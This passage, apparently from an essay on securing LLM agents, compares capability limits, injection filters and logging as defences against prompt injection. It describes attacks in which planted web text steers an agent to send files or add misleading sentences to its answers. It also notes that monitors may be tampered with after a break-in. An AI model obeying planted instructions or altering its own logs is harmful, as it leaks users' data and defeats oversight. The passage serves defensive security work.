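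Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. Their argument is based on how the designs work rather than on measured attack rates, so it depends less on a particular collection of attacks. An error in the software that enforces a design could still invalidate it.

### What filters can still do

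Willison objects to using AI to detect prompt injection because an attacker needs to find only the small share of attacks that the detector misses. As he puts it, "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He is right if only the filter stops an agent from giving away private data.

But limits on actions don't prevent harm that comes from the answer itself, as when someone asks a chatbot for help making a weapon. The chatbot can answer without using a tool, and because the user is the attacker, separating trusted requests from untrusted data doesn't help either. The operator has to rely on the model's training and on filters that examine the request and the answer, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

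Limits on what an agent can do also fail to stop some attacks. One AgentDojo attack tries only to add a sentence to the agent's final answer. It requires no tool call, and CapLite doesn't defend against it. CaMeL can fix who receives an email but can't ensure that a summary in the email is accurate. A filter that removes even some of the planted text makes such manipulation less common. Here a miss usually results in a misleading sentence rather than a stolen file, so the operator can choose a stricter threshold for flagging text, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

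Filters and logs can also reveal attempts that the limits have blocked. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. He recommends recording enough information to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Ptacek and Newsham also valued intrusion detection partly because its records could help trace an attack's origin. They warned that operators should no longer trust the monitor's reports after a successful break-in. An operator should therefore store an agent's logs where the agent can't change them.

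A blocked action can be more informative than a classifier's score. If an agent tries to send a file to an address that appears only on a web page, a reviewer can see from the log which file was at risk, where it would have gone, and which page to examine. The attempt may still be innocent, since the user might have asked the agent to find the address there, but the reviewer can check before anything is sent.
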